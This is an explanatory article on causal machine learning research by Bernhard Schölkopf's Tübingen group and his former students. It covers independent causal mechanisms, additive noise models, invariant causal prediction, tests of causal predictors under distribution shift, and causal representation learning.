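# Bernhard Schölkopf's students and collaborators in causal machine learning

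## The Empirical Inference department and its principles

Researchers in causal machine learning try to find out which quantities cause which others, and to use that knowledge in prediction. Ordinary machine learning relies on whatever correlations the training data contain, which works well as long as conditions stay the same. Many researchers in the causal field trained or worked in the Empirical Inference department of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, under its director Bernhard Schölkopf. They include Jonas Peters, Kun Zhang, Francesco Locatello, Julius von Kügelgen, Niki Kilbertus and Zhijing Jin.

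Schölkopf, born in 1968, became known for his work on kernel methods. These algorithms use data only through a measure of similarity between pairs of points, which lets them fit curved patterns with linear mathematics. He founded the Empirical Inference department in 2001, then part of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, and turned to causal inference from about 2005. On his institute page, *Bernhard Schölkopf*, he says he is particularly interested in the causal structures beneath statistical dependences. The department's title is broader. On the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Empirical Inference* page, it covers both learning to predict new data from the same source and inferring causal structure from statistics.

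The department's causal work began partly with Dominik Janzing, who had studied physics and worked on quantum thermodynamics. In 2003 he and a student, Xiaohai Sun, started a project on causal inference at the University of Karlsruhe. It grew into a joint project with the Max Planck institute. Janzing moved to Tübingen in 2007 and founded the causal inference group there with Schölkopf. He has since left, but he contributed as much as Schölkopf to much of the theory described below.

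### How the department trains people

Max Planck institutes do not award doctorates, so their students need a university to grant their degrees. The department and the University of Cambridge Machine Learning Group launched a joint programme in 2014. Students have supervisors on both sides, spend roughly three of their four years in one city and one in the other, and receive a Cambridge degree. The Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems (2025) offers a similar arrangement with ETH Zürich. Its students have one adviser from each side, complete a compulsory twelve-month exchange and receive an ETH degree. A doctoral school with the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen takes its tenth intake in 2026, according to Cyber Valley's *Funded Doctoral Positions at the International Max Planck Research School*.

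Joint supervision has an intellectual effect too. Jin, in ELLIS's *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025), credits it with making her topic possible: Schölkopf brought the causality, and Mrinmaya Sachan at ETH guided the language processing. (ELLIS is a European network of AI researchers that Schölkopf co-founded.)

The department also employs researchers who already hold doctorates. Schölkopf co-founded the Machine Learning Summer Schools, which reach students well beyond Tübingen. More than 250 students attended the fiftieth school, held in Tübingen in August and September 2026, where Locatello was one of the lecturers. ELLIS reported that causality came up repeatedly and that the speakers disagreed about it. Some expected language models to learn it from more data and larger scale, while others wanted to build it into the architecture.

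The six have different ties to the department. Peters took his doctorate with Schölkopf, Janzing and the ETH statistician Peter Bühlmann, then returned to Tübingen to lead the causality group before moving to Denmark in 2016, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jonas Peters, associate professor in Statistics*. Die Junge Akademie's *Jonas Peters* now lists him at ETH. Zhang was never Schölkopf's student. He finished his doctorate in Hong Kong in 2005 and held a postdoctoral post in Helsinki before working in Tübingen, according to an undated career summary on the site of UTAS, an Omani university. The same summary lists him as on leave from Carnegie Mellon to work at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Kun Zhang* lists him as a professor there without mentioning leave.

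Schölkopf and Gunnar Rätsch of ETH co-advised Locatello, according to ELICSIR's *Francesco Locatello*. ISTA's *Locatello Group* dates his doctorate to 2020. Von Kügelgen's website lists Schölkopf and Adrian Weller of Cambridge as his advisers. He now works with Peters, another of the six. The source for Kilbertus is Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Prof. Niki Kilbertus*. Jin's dissertation, *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, earned an honourable mention from the University of Tübingen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *News & Awards*. She has kept a post in Germany, according to the University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin*.

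| Researcher | Tie to the department | Present post |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Peters | Doctoral student of Schölkopf, Janzing and Bühlmann; later head of the causality group | Department of Mathematics, ETH Zürich |
| Kun Zhang | Employed researcher, 2010–2014; doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong | Professor of philosophy, Carnegie Mellon University; also professor at MBZUAI, according to UTAS |
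| Francesco Locatello | Co-supervised doctoral student (ETH Zürich, with Rätsch) | Assistant professor, ISTA (Institute of Science and Technology Austria) |
| Julius von Kügelgen | Co-supervised doctoral student (Cambridge, with Weller) | Postdoctoral researcher, ETH Zürich |
| Niki Kilbertus | Doctoral student in the Cambridge–Tübingen programme, 2016–2020 | Professor, Technical University of Munich; group leader, Helmholtz Munich |
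| Zhijing Jin | Co-supervised doctoral student (with Sachan of ETH), then postdoctoral researcher | Assistant professor, University of Toronto; research scientist, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems |

### Causal models, interventions and shifts

What these people share is a way of writing down causes. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

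Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ for everything else that affects it. The noise terms Uᵢ are independent of one another. If two of them varied together, they would have a common cause the model left out. Drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its effects turns the equations into a graph, and in the standard version the arrows never form a loop.

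In a model of weather stations, each station has an altitude A and an average yearly temperature T. Altitude affects temperature, so the equations are A := U_A and T := f(A, U_T). The sign := means that the right side determines the left, and not the reverse. Moving a station up a mountain lowers its temperature readings, but putting a heater next to its thermometer doesn't change its altitude.

Both of those are interventions, which are changes to one or more mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes, written as the conditional distribution of the variable given those causes. An experimenter may fix a variable at a constant value, or change its function or noise while leaving it free to vary. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), which set the agenda for learning causal variables from raw data, illustrates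 why prediction alone cannot answer questions about interventions. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. A causal model gives a distribution for every possible intervention, rather than the single distribution that a statistical model describes.

The extra content makes a causal model harder to identify, since data gathered by passive observation often cannot settle which model is right. For example, stork numbers and human births are correlated across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. If only these two variables are observed, all three explanations can produce exactly the same data, so choosing between them requires a further assumption.

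This becomes a practical problem for machine learning under distribution shift, when the data a model was trained on differ from the data it is used on. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, gives the example of a vision system that fails to recognise a cow because it is standing on a beach. In causal terms, some mechanism has changed between environments (sets of conditions under which data are collected), and it is useful to know which mechanism changed.

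### One distribution, two factorisations

A causal model splits the joint distribution of its variables into one factor per mechanism:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | causes of xᵢ)

Probability theory permits many other splits, since any ordering of the variables gives a valid one. For the weather stations there are two:

p(a, t) = p(a) p(t | a) = p(t) p(a | t)

As descriptions of one country the two are equally good. The difference appears when Schölkopf compares Austria with Switzerland. The countries have different mixes of high and low stations, so p(a) changes. The physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so p(t | a) can stay nearly as it was. In the reverse factorisation nothing need survive, because both factors contain p(a):

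p(t) = ∫ p(t | a) p(a) da and p(a | t) = p(t | a) p(a) / p(t)

In an invented example, 80% of low stations and 20% of high ones count as warm in both countries. In the first country, half of the stations are high, so 50% of all stations are warm, and a warm station has a 20% chance of being high. In the second country, 80% of the stations are high, so 32% of all stations are warm, and a warm station has a 50% chance of being high. Changing only the mix of altitudes has altered both reverse factors. Someone who learned to guess temperature from altitude in the first country could use the same method in the second, but someone who learned to guess altitude from temperature would have to relearn it.

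The factor p(t | a) can also change, because latitude affects temperature too. For example, it would differ between Austria and Norway. A factor is stable only to the extent that it includes all the relevant causes or the missing ones stay constant.

### Independent causal mechanisms

The group generalized the lesson of the weather stations into an assumption called the independent causal mechanisms (ICM) principle, under which the mechanisms of a system do not inform or influence one another. Knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others, and changing one leaves the others unchanged. The variables themselves can still be dependent. For example, altitude and temperature are strongly related even though the distribution of altitudes is unrelated to the physics of cooling air.

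The half about influence is easy to picture. The half about information needs a definition, because a mechanism is not a random quantity and ordinary statistical independence does not apply to it. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, supplied one from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two mechanisms are independent if describing them together saves nothing over describing them separately, so that, up to a constant,

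K(p(cause), p(effect | cause)) = K(p(cause)) + K(p(effect | cause))

This helps with the problem of the storks, because the equation usually fails in the wrong direction. One of their examples has a cause X that takes two values with equal probability, and an effect Y that follows a bell curve shifted left or right depending on X. If the shift is large enough, the distribution of Y has two humps. The system can be described from X to Y as a coin toss followed by a shift. A description from Y to X has to start with a two-humped curve that nothing explains, then add a rule for guessing X from Y whose tipping point happens to lie exactly in the valley between the humps. The two parts of this backward description share information, which marks it as the wrong one.

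The definition's drawback is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss computable substitutes, and every practical method relies on one. A method can therefore fail without refuting the principle, and its success supports the principle only indirectly. The definition also applies to physics, the field in which Janzing trained. If the initial state of a physical system and the laws governing its motion are independent in this sense, the complexity of the state cannot fall over time, which Schölkopf reads as a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

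### Sparse mechanism shift

Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in only a few mechanisms. Most factors in a causal factorisation then stay the same in a new environment, while many or all of the factors in any other factorisation may change at once.

In their introduction, Schölkopf and colleagues call the hypothesis a consequence of the ICM principle, but their later wording, "consistent with", seems more accurate. Under the principle, a change in one mechanism does not force a change in another. This does not imply that events tend to affect one mechanism at a time, and a war or a pandemic plainly affects many, so the hypothesis is a separate assumption about what changes are like.

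In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), a group mostly in Montreal, showed how knowing the causal direction would help a learner adapt when only one mechanism changes. They took two variables, A causing B, each with N possible values. A table for p(a) has N − 1 free numbers, and a table for p(b | a) has N(N − 1). If only p(a) changes, a learner that has the direction right must re-estimate N − 1 numbers. A learner that has it backwards stores p(b) and p(a | b), both of which change, so it must re-estimate all N² − 1. With N = 10, the first learner re-estimates 9 numbers and the second re-estimates 99.

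In 10,000 simulated runs with N = 10, the correct model adapted faster, and the gap was widest over the first 10 to 20 examples from the new distribution. With enough data, the two models performed equally well. Bengio and colleagues point out that the advantage also shrinks if the change is in p(b | a) instead. The runs used synthetic data with a sparse change built in, so they test how useful the hypothesis would be if true, not whether real shifts are sparse.

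### What was new and what was inherited

Very little of this vocabulary started in Tübingen. Structural causal models with interventions came to the group from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. The idea that mechanisms can change separately is older and comes from economics. In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation of an economic model leaves the others intact. By 1948, Ragnar Frisch, Haavelmo and others were writing about the "autonomy" of economic relations. The historian of economics Kevin Hoover credits Herbert Simon with the criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this history and name Simon's criterion as a forerunner of sparse mechanism shift.

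The group contributed mainly the half of the principle about information. Before the 2008 paper, Sun, Janzing and Schölkopf had a looser version, the "principle of plausible Markov kernels", which preferred whichever causal direction gave the simpler conditional distributions. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which applied the stricter version to everyday prediction, traces it to Janzing and Schölkopf, who were inspired by 2007 work by Lemeire and Dirkx. It calls the assumption "independence of mechanism and input" and notes how close it is to what economists call exogeneity. The broader formulation for whole systems of variables appears in the 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf. Schölkopf writes that the contribution "may be in unifying" the older notions with informational independence, and in showing that quite general measures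 of independence are enough.

The name "sparse mechanism shift" dates from the 2021 paper, but Schölkopf had stated the idea without the name in 2019, the same year as the Montreal experiments. Schölkopf and colleagues list earlier forms of the idea, including the 2012 paper and a 2013 paper led by Zhang. The Tübingen and Montreal lines of work were never fully separate, since Bengio co-authored the 2021 paper and his group had already cited the Tübingen textbook in 2019.

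Pearl had come close to the practical use of these ideas. In his account, a mechanism stays invariant when outside influences act on other mechanisms. He suggested that the search for causes might work best with data collected over time under slightly varying conditions, because such variation breaks accidental independences but preserves structural ones.

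## Jonas Peters and Kun Zhang on prediction when conditions change

Pearl's suggestion depends on data from several sets of conditions. Peters and Zhang started with only two variables, observed under one set of conditions and without an experiment. The additive noise model, which their circle developed for that problem, led both of them to ask how to predict after conditions change.

### Additive noise models

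Telling cause from effect in a pair like storks and births takes an extra assumption. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, proposed one. Peters was a co-author, and the acknowledgements thank Zhang for finding an error in the manuscript. They assumed that an effect Y is some function of its cause X plus noise:

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X

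In the model Y = f(X) + N, the noise N is independent of X, which means that Y scatters around f(X) in the same way at every value of X. A model in the opposite direction, X = g(Y) + Ñ, would require Ñ to be independent of Y, and usually no such model fits.

A pair of dice illustrates why. Let X be the roll of one die, N the roll of another and Y their sum. Whatever X is, Y exceeds it by a number from 1 to 6, each equally likely. When predicting X from Y, a total of 2 means that X must be 1, while a total of 7 leaves all six values possible. The spread of X depends on Y, so the backward model fails.

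The main exception is a linear f with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions for both X and N, where the model fits equally well in both directions. Earlier work had shown that non-Gaussian noise reveals the direction in linear models, and Hoyer and colleagues showed that curvature in f can do the same. They proved that a backward model exists only if f, the noise and the distribution of X together satisfy a particular differential equation. For a given f and noise distribution, the distributions of X that satisfy it form a family with at most three free parameters, while the space of all possible distributions is infinite-dimensional, so a backward model is possible only in very special cases.

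The method fits a curve predicting Y from X and tests whether the residuals (the errors left over) are independent of X. A low p-value counts against the model because it means the residuals depend on the supposed cause. The method then swaps the variables and repeats the test. If both directions pass or both fail, the result is inconclusive. Hoyer and colleagues reported three real examples in which the causal direction was obvious.

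| Data | p-value, correct direction | p-value, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser: length of an eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone (a shellfish): age → shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 349 German weather stations: altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The method chose the correct direction each time, though the correct model did not always fit well. For the weather stations, even the correct model would fail at the 2% threshold the researchers used in their simulations. In a larger test in 2016, Joris Mooij, Peters and colleagues ran the method on 100 pairs of real variables, and it was right only about 63% of the time, give or take 10 points.

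Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen (2009) extended the additive noise model by allowing a further distortion of the output, Y = h(f(X) + N) with h invertible, which suits data from a sensor that distorts its readings. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, extended the approach from pairs of variables to whole causal graphs.

### Causal and anticausal learning

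Peters and Zhang worked with Schölkopf and other colleagues on the 2012 paper *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, in which they examined what a known causal direction implies for ordinary prediction. Causal learning predicts an effect from its causes, and anticausal learning predicts a cause from its effects. Anticausal problems are common. Handwriting recognition is one example, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the software predicts the intended digit from that image.

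The paper's main prediction concerns semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of p(x), which helps only if p(x) carries information about p(y | x). In the causal direction, x is the cause, so under the ICM principle p(x) carries no information about the mechanism p(y | x), and unlabelled inputs should not help. In the anticausal direction, x is the effect, so its distribution reflects y. For example, if a disease splits patients' readings into two clusters, unlabelled readings are enough to locate the gap between them, which is a sensible place to divide sick from healthy.

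To test this, the authors sorted data sets from three published comparisons by causal direction and reanalysed the results:

- **Eight benchmark data sets, 11 semi-supervised methods.** Unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded data sets. They did not significantly help on the only causal one.
- **26 data sets, six basic classifiers.** Unlabelled data helped on several anticausal or confounded data sets and on none of the three causal ones.
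- **31 regression data sets.** Error fell on all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.0156) and changed little on most of the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is thin. The p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest this test can produce with seven data sets, and a non-significant result on nine others cannot show that the effect is zero. The sorting was also subjective, as the authors acknowledge, although they sorted the regression data before the analysis.

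The same reasoning applies to distribution shift. As with the weather stations, the distribution of the effect given the cause is the part likely to stay stable. In an anticausal problem, this distribution is p(x | y), so a learner can keep it, update p(y) and recompute p(y | x) with Bayes' rule.

### Zhang's work on domain adaptation

The recomputation requires the new p(y), which is hard to get when the new environment has inputs but no labels. Zhang, Schölkopf, Krikamol Muandet and Zhikun Wang addressed this problem in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), assuming that Y causes X.

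Under target shift only p(y) changes, and the learner can estimate the change from the new inputs. In an invented example, a medical test comes out positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones, and half of the people in the training data are sick. In a new town 32% of tests are positive. If q is the share of people there who are sick, then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.32, so q is 20%. The learner can then weight each sick person in the training data by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each healthy person by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A positive result now means a 50% chance of being sick instead of 80%. For continuous data, Zhang and colleagues used kernel methods to find weights that make the training inputs resemble the new ones.

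Under conditional shift, p(x | y) changes instead, for example when a new camera makes every picture brighter. The unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine an arbitrary change of this kind, so the paper allows only shifts and rescalings of the features. It also covers the case where both p(y) and p(x | y) change.

Many methods use a cruder strategy, learning features whose overall distribution is the same in the old and new environments. In 2019 Han Zhao, Zhang and colleagues proved that this can backfire when the environments have different proportions of each label. A model can do well in training and match the distributions but still fail in the new environment.

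Zhang also works on finding causal graphs from data that mix several environments. With Biwei Huang and others, he developed a method that adds the environment's label to the graph as an extra variable. If a variable still depends on that label given its causes, its mechanism differs between environments. The method is part of causal-learn, an open-source Python package from Zhang and his collaborators that also includes additive noise models and older search algorithms from Carnegie Mellon. Much of his recent research concerns latent variables.

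### Invariant causal prediction

Peters used changes between environments to find the causes of a chosen variable. A prediction from causes should keep working when conditions change, so Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed searching for predictions with that property. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has four steps:

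1. Collect data from several environments, none of which alters the mechanism of the target Y.
2. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, fit a model of Y and test whether it is the same in all environments.
3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Report only the features that all of these subsets share.

If the data include all the direct causes of Y, the set of true causes is invariant and will pass the test, except with a small error probability that the user chooses. When it does pass, any variable that appears in every passing subset must be a true cause. The procedure therefore rarely selects a variable that is not a cause, though it may miss some real causes.

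An invented example shows both sides. Let X1 be a risk factor, Y the severity of a disease and X2 a symptom:

Y = 2·X1 + N and X2 = Y + M

X1, N and M are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a second environment has different variances for X1 and M. Only the subset {X1} gives the same model in both environments, so ICP correctly reports X1. If only the variance of M differs, Y has the same distribution in both environments, and the empty subset passes too. The two passing subsets share no variables, so ICP reports none.

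In practice, ICP often returns an empty set, according to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026). This happens when the environments are too similar or when a hidden variable affects both Y and the features. In gene-expression data with many unobserved variables, no subset of features passed the invariance test. Even if ICP finds one of two causes, a prediction from that cause alone can fail when the other one shifts.

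Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf brought much of this work together in *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017), a free textbook from MIT Press. Its opening chapters cover the two-variable case, where the older graph-based methods cannot determine which variable causes the other. Separate chapters connect causal direction to semi-supervised learning and distribution shift.

Peters's later work no longer requires full invariance. Anchor regression, which he developed with Dominik Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, adds a penalty to ordinary regression when a model's average error differs between environments. The parameter γ controls the penalty. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and higher values protect against larger shifts of the kind already present in the training data. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), which Peters co-wrote, deals with curved relationships.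 Training data don't determine how a curve continues beyond their range, so the paper's method extends the curve as a straight line. With Juan Gamella and Bühlmann, Peters has also built "causal chambers", small physical devices with known causal structure, such as a light tunnel, that provide real data for checking causal methods.

### How large a shift has to be

The disease example also shows when using only causes gives better predictions. The causal predictor, 2·X1, has error N, so its mean squared error is 1 however noisy the symptom becomes. The best predictor trained on both features, (2·X1 + X2)/2, has error (N − M)/2, so its mean squared error is (1 + Var M)/4.

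| Var M | Causes only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The causal predictor does not catch up in accuracy until the symptom's noise variance triples. Causal prediction limits the worst-case error but is less accurate under mild shifts.

The limit also depends on Y's own mechanism staying the same. If the coefficient 2 falls to 1 in a new environment and all the variances stay at 1, the causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 2, while the error of the predictor with both features rises only from 0.5 to 0.75. The symptom depends on the disease in the new environment, so including it partly corrects for the outdated coefficient.

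### The Nastl and Hardt test

The main empirical challenge came from Schölkopf's institute. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains (their word for environments), so they could train models in some domains and test them in another.

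Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the target, and the target is unlikely to influence them. "Arguably causal" features include these and any others that plausibly influence the target. Of the 25 features for diabetes, four are causal, such as education and former smoking. Seventeen are arguably causal, including those four as well as obesity and diet. High blood pressure is anticausal because diabetes raises the risk of it. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and chose settings by accuracy in the training domains.

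In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy in both old and new domains, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features also beat those with the strictly causal ones. In the five tasks with anticausal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Methods designed to learn invariant predictions did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

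Moderate shifts could explain much of this, as in the disease example with Var M below 3, but they cannot explain why causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains as all-feature models did. All-feature models had a significantly smaller drop in seven tasks. Causal models did better on this measure only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common outcome. If the causal features had included every cause and the target's mechanism had stayed fixed, the causal models' accuracy should have dropped less.

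The causal sets were probably incomplete. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt counted five features out of 7,491 as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority answer. The comparison with arguably causal features is fairer. Models using those features had a drop in accuracy indistinguishable from that of all-feature models in 15 tasks. So the study is strong evidence against discarding non-causal features from tables like these, but weaker evidence about how a complete set of causes would perform. Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. They say it is up to the theory's proponents to find real data sets where causal methods perform better.

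### Replies and newer tests

In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, including Zhang's 2013 co-author Muandet, argue that hidden confounding can change the relation between a cause and its effect. Suppose an unmeasured factor, such as a state's economic policy, affects both household income and the use of food stamps. If that factor changes between states, the relation between income and food stamps changes too, even though income is a real cause of food stamp use. Features that carry information about the hidden factor then improve predictions, whether or not they are causes.

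The theory fits the results, but the evidence that confounding caused them is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found every type of shift they measured in eight of the data sets, but changes in the target's own mechanism could also produce those shifts. Some of their estimates are also impossible if read literally, because the measured change in p(y | x) is about 2 for seven data sets, and a yes-or-no outcome can carry at most 1 bit of information.

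Their accuracy figures help to locate the loss. These are averages in new domains for the two standard models:

| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |

Nearly all of the loss comes from dropping plausible causes. Leaving out the remaining features lowers XGBoost's performance by 0.28 points and slightly improves the neural network's.

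In a larger study, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) separated feature selection from distribution shift by generating 3,450 artificial tasks with no shift. A variable's Markov boundary consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. With unlimited data, adding other features to the boundary doesn't improve predictions of the variable. Giving models the true boundary instead of all the features reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a simple linear method, but by only 4% for XGBoost, which already ignores most irrelevant features.

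Boundaries estimated from the data rarely beat using all the features. One search algorithm finished only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. Leaving out a relevant feature did more harm than including a useless one, and the algorithms tended to leave out too many. This puts any cautious selection method, including ICP, at a disadvantage.

Anchor regression has done better on real data. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), Londschien, Burger and colleagues applied it and a tree-based version to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted circulatory failure, kidney failure and two related blood measurements. The penalty improved predictions for databases left out of the training data, particularly the most dissimilar ones, where the theory suggests it should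 help. They expected a database from a Chinese children's hospital to be among the most different, since nearly all the others cover only adults.

A few labelled cases from the new environment can remove the need to choose a predictor in advance. In the disease example with Var M = 5, a model refitted to the new conditions would give the symptom less weight and reach an error of 5/6, lower than either old predictor's. If there are too few cases to refit a model, a learner can still use them to choose between the existing predictors. Kostin and colleagues proved that, for linear models, this takes a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the predictors' errors, and that no algorithm can choose reliably with far fewer. Large shifts make Δ large, so a handful of cases can be enough. Near Var M = 3 the two errors are almost equal, so choosing takes many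 cases, but the wrong choice adds little error.

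## Francesco Locatello, Julius von Kügelgen and the growth of causal representation learning

The methods described so far start from a table whose columns are meaningful variables, such as altitude or income. A photograph has only pixels, and each pixel depends on several variables, such as an object's position, its colour and the lighting. Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables, and the causal relations between them, from raw data. Locatello and von Kügelgen have both done much of their work on this problem. Locatello's work on it began with a proof that a simpler version of the problem has no solution.

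### The impossibility result

In the 2010s, many researchers tried to learn "disentangled" representations of images, in which each number represents one factor, such as the size of an object. They assumed that the factors were independent and trained their models only on unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

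Two factors are enough to illustrate why. Let z1 and z2 be independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0 and variance 1). Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

y1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and y2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

The cloud looks the same as before, and y1 and y2 are also independent standard Gaussians. A model built on y1 and y2 can therefore fit the images just as well as one built on z1 and z2, even though changing z1 changes both y1 and y2.

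Other distributions have the same problem, because one can reshape each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the axes and then undo the reshaping. The theorem shows that any two or more independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many alternatives in which every new coordinate depends on every old one and the data look exactly the same.

Much of this was already known. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen (later Zhang's co-author) and Petteri Pajunen had published a similar result for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to separate independent sources, such as voices, from recordings that mix them. Locatello and colleagues credit that work and say their main addition is an explicit way to construct the fully entangled alternatives.

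The theorem is about arbitrary data, so existing methods might still have worked on actual images. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods, six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images, and scored the results with six measures. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it.

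The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good ones.

There was also no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Measures such as reconstruction error did not consistently track disentanglement. Settings that had scored well matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the measure also changed. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that disentanglement measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

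Locatello and colleagues also found no sign that higher disentanglement scores reliably let a model learn later tasks from fewer examples. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than the rest because few of their models were well disentangled.

### The 2021 agenda

Locatello and colleagues suggested looking for extra information in grouped images, sequences over time or interactions with the world, and named independent causal mechanisms as one possible source of assumptions. In a 2020 paper, Locatello and others showed that pairs of images can provide enough information if only some of the factors differ between them.

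The 2021 agenda paper made this a general programme. Schölkopf and Locatello contributed equally to it, and their co-authors included Nan Rosemary Ke, Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and Nal Kalchbrenner of Google. Schölkopf and colleagues wrote an image X as an unknown function of a few causal variables,

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

and the variables S₁ to Sₙ follow a structural causal model. Earlier work on disentanglement is the special case in which no variable causes any other. That case is often unrealistic. Forks and knives tend to appear together, for example, but a good representation should still treat them as separate things.

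The paper set out three problems: finding such variables, learning mechanisms that a system can reuse in new tasks, and building models that let an agent predict the results of its actions. It proposed using sparse mechanism shift to supply the missing information. When a finger knocks over a cube, many pixels change but only a few of the right variables do, so a learner can look for the description in which few variables change.

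Schölkopf and colleagues sketched a network for causal representation learning, with an encoder that turns an image into noise terms, a causal model that turns the noise terms into variables, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the variables. They did not claim to have solved the problem, and wrote that the variables a learner can recover depend on which shifts and interventions the data contain.

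They also treated objects as natural building blocks, since an intervention can usually target one object without touching the others. Locatello had also worked on Slot Attention, a method for dividing an image into objects. His thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), lists it alongside the impossibility study and the agenda paper.

### How a change reveals the right variables

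An intervention can help in the example of the two Gaussians. Suppose it raises the variance of z1 from 1 to 4 and leaves z2 alone. This changes one mechanism in the true coordinates. In the rotated coordinates, y1 and y2 now each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so they are no longer independent. A learner with data from before and after the intervention can therefore reject this rotation, and every other rotation except those that only swap the axes or flip their signs.

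Hyvärinen and his collaborators had used the same kind of information for years. He and Hiroshi Morioka showed in 2016 that changes over time can make nonlinear ICA identifiable, and later results used other labels instead of time, such as the environment. These results assume the sources are independent once the label is known. Causal representation learning can't rely on this assumption, because its variables may cause one another.

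In self-supervised learning, a program makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and trains a network to represent both copies alike and other images differently. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gave an early theoretical explanation of this method, which already worked in practice. It divides the latent variables into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they may change. Content may cause style, but not the reverse. If a smooth, invertible function generates the images from these variables, the network learns all of the content and none of the style.

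The guarantee applies to the content variables as a group and does not separate them from one another. What counts as content also depends on the alterations. A network trained on recoloured copies learns to ignore colour, which is fine for recognising dogs but not for judging whether a tomato is ripe.

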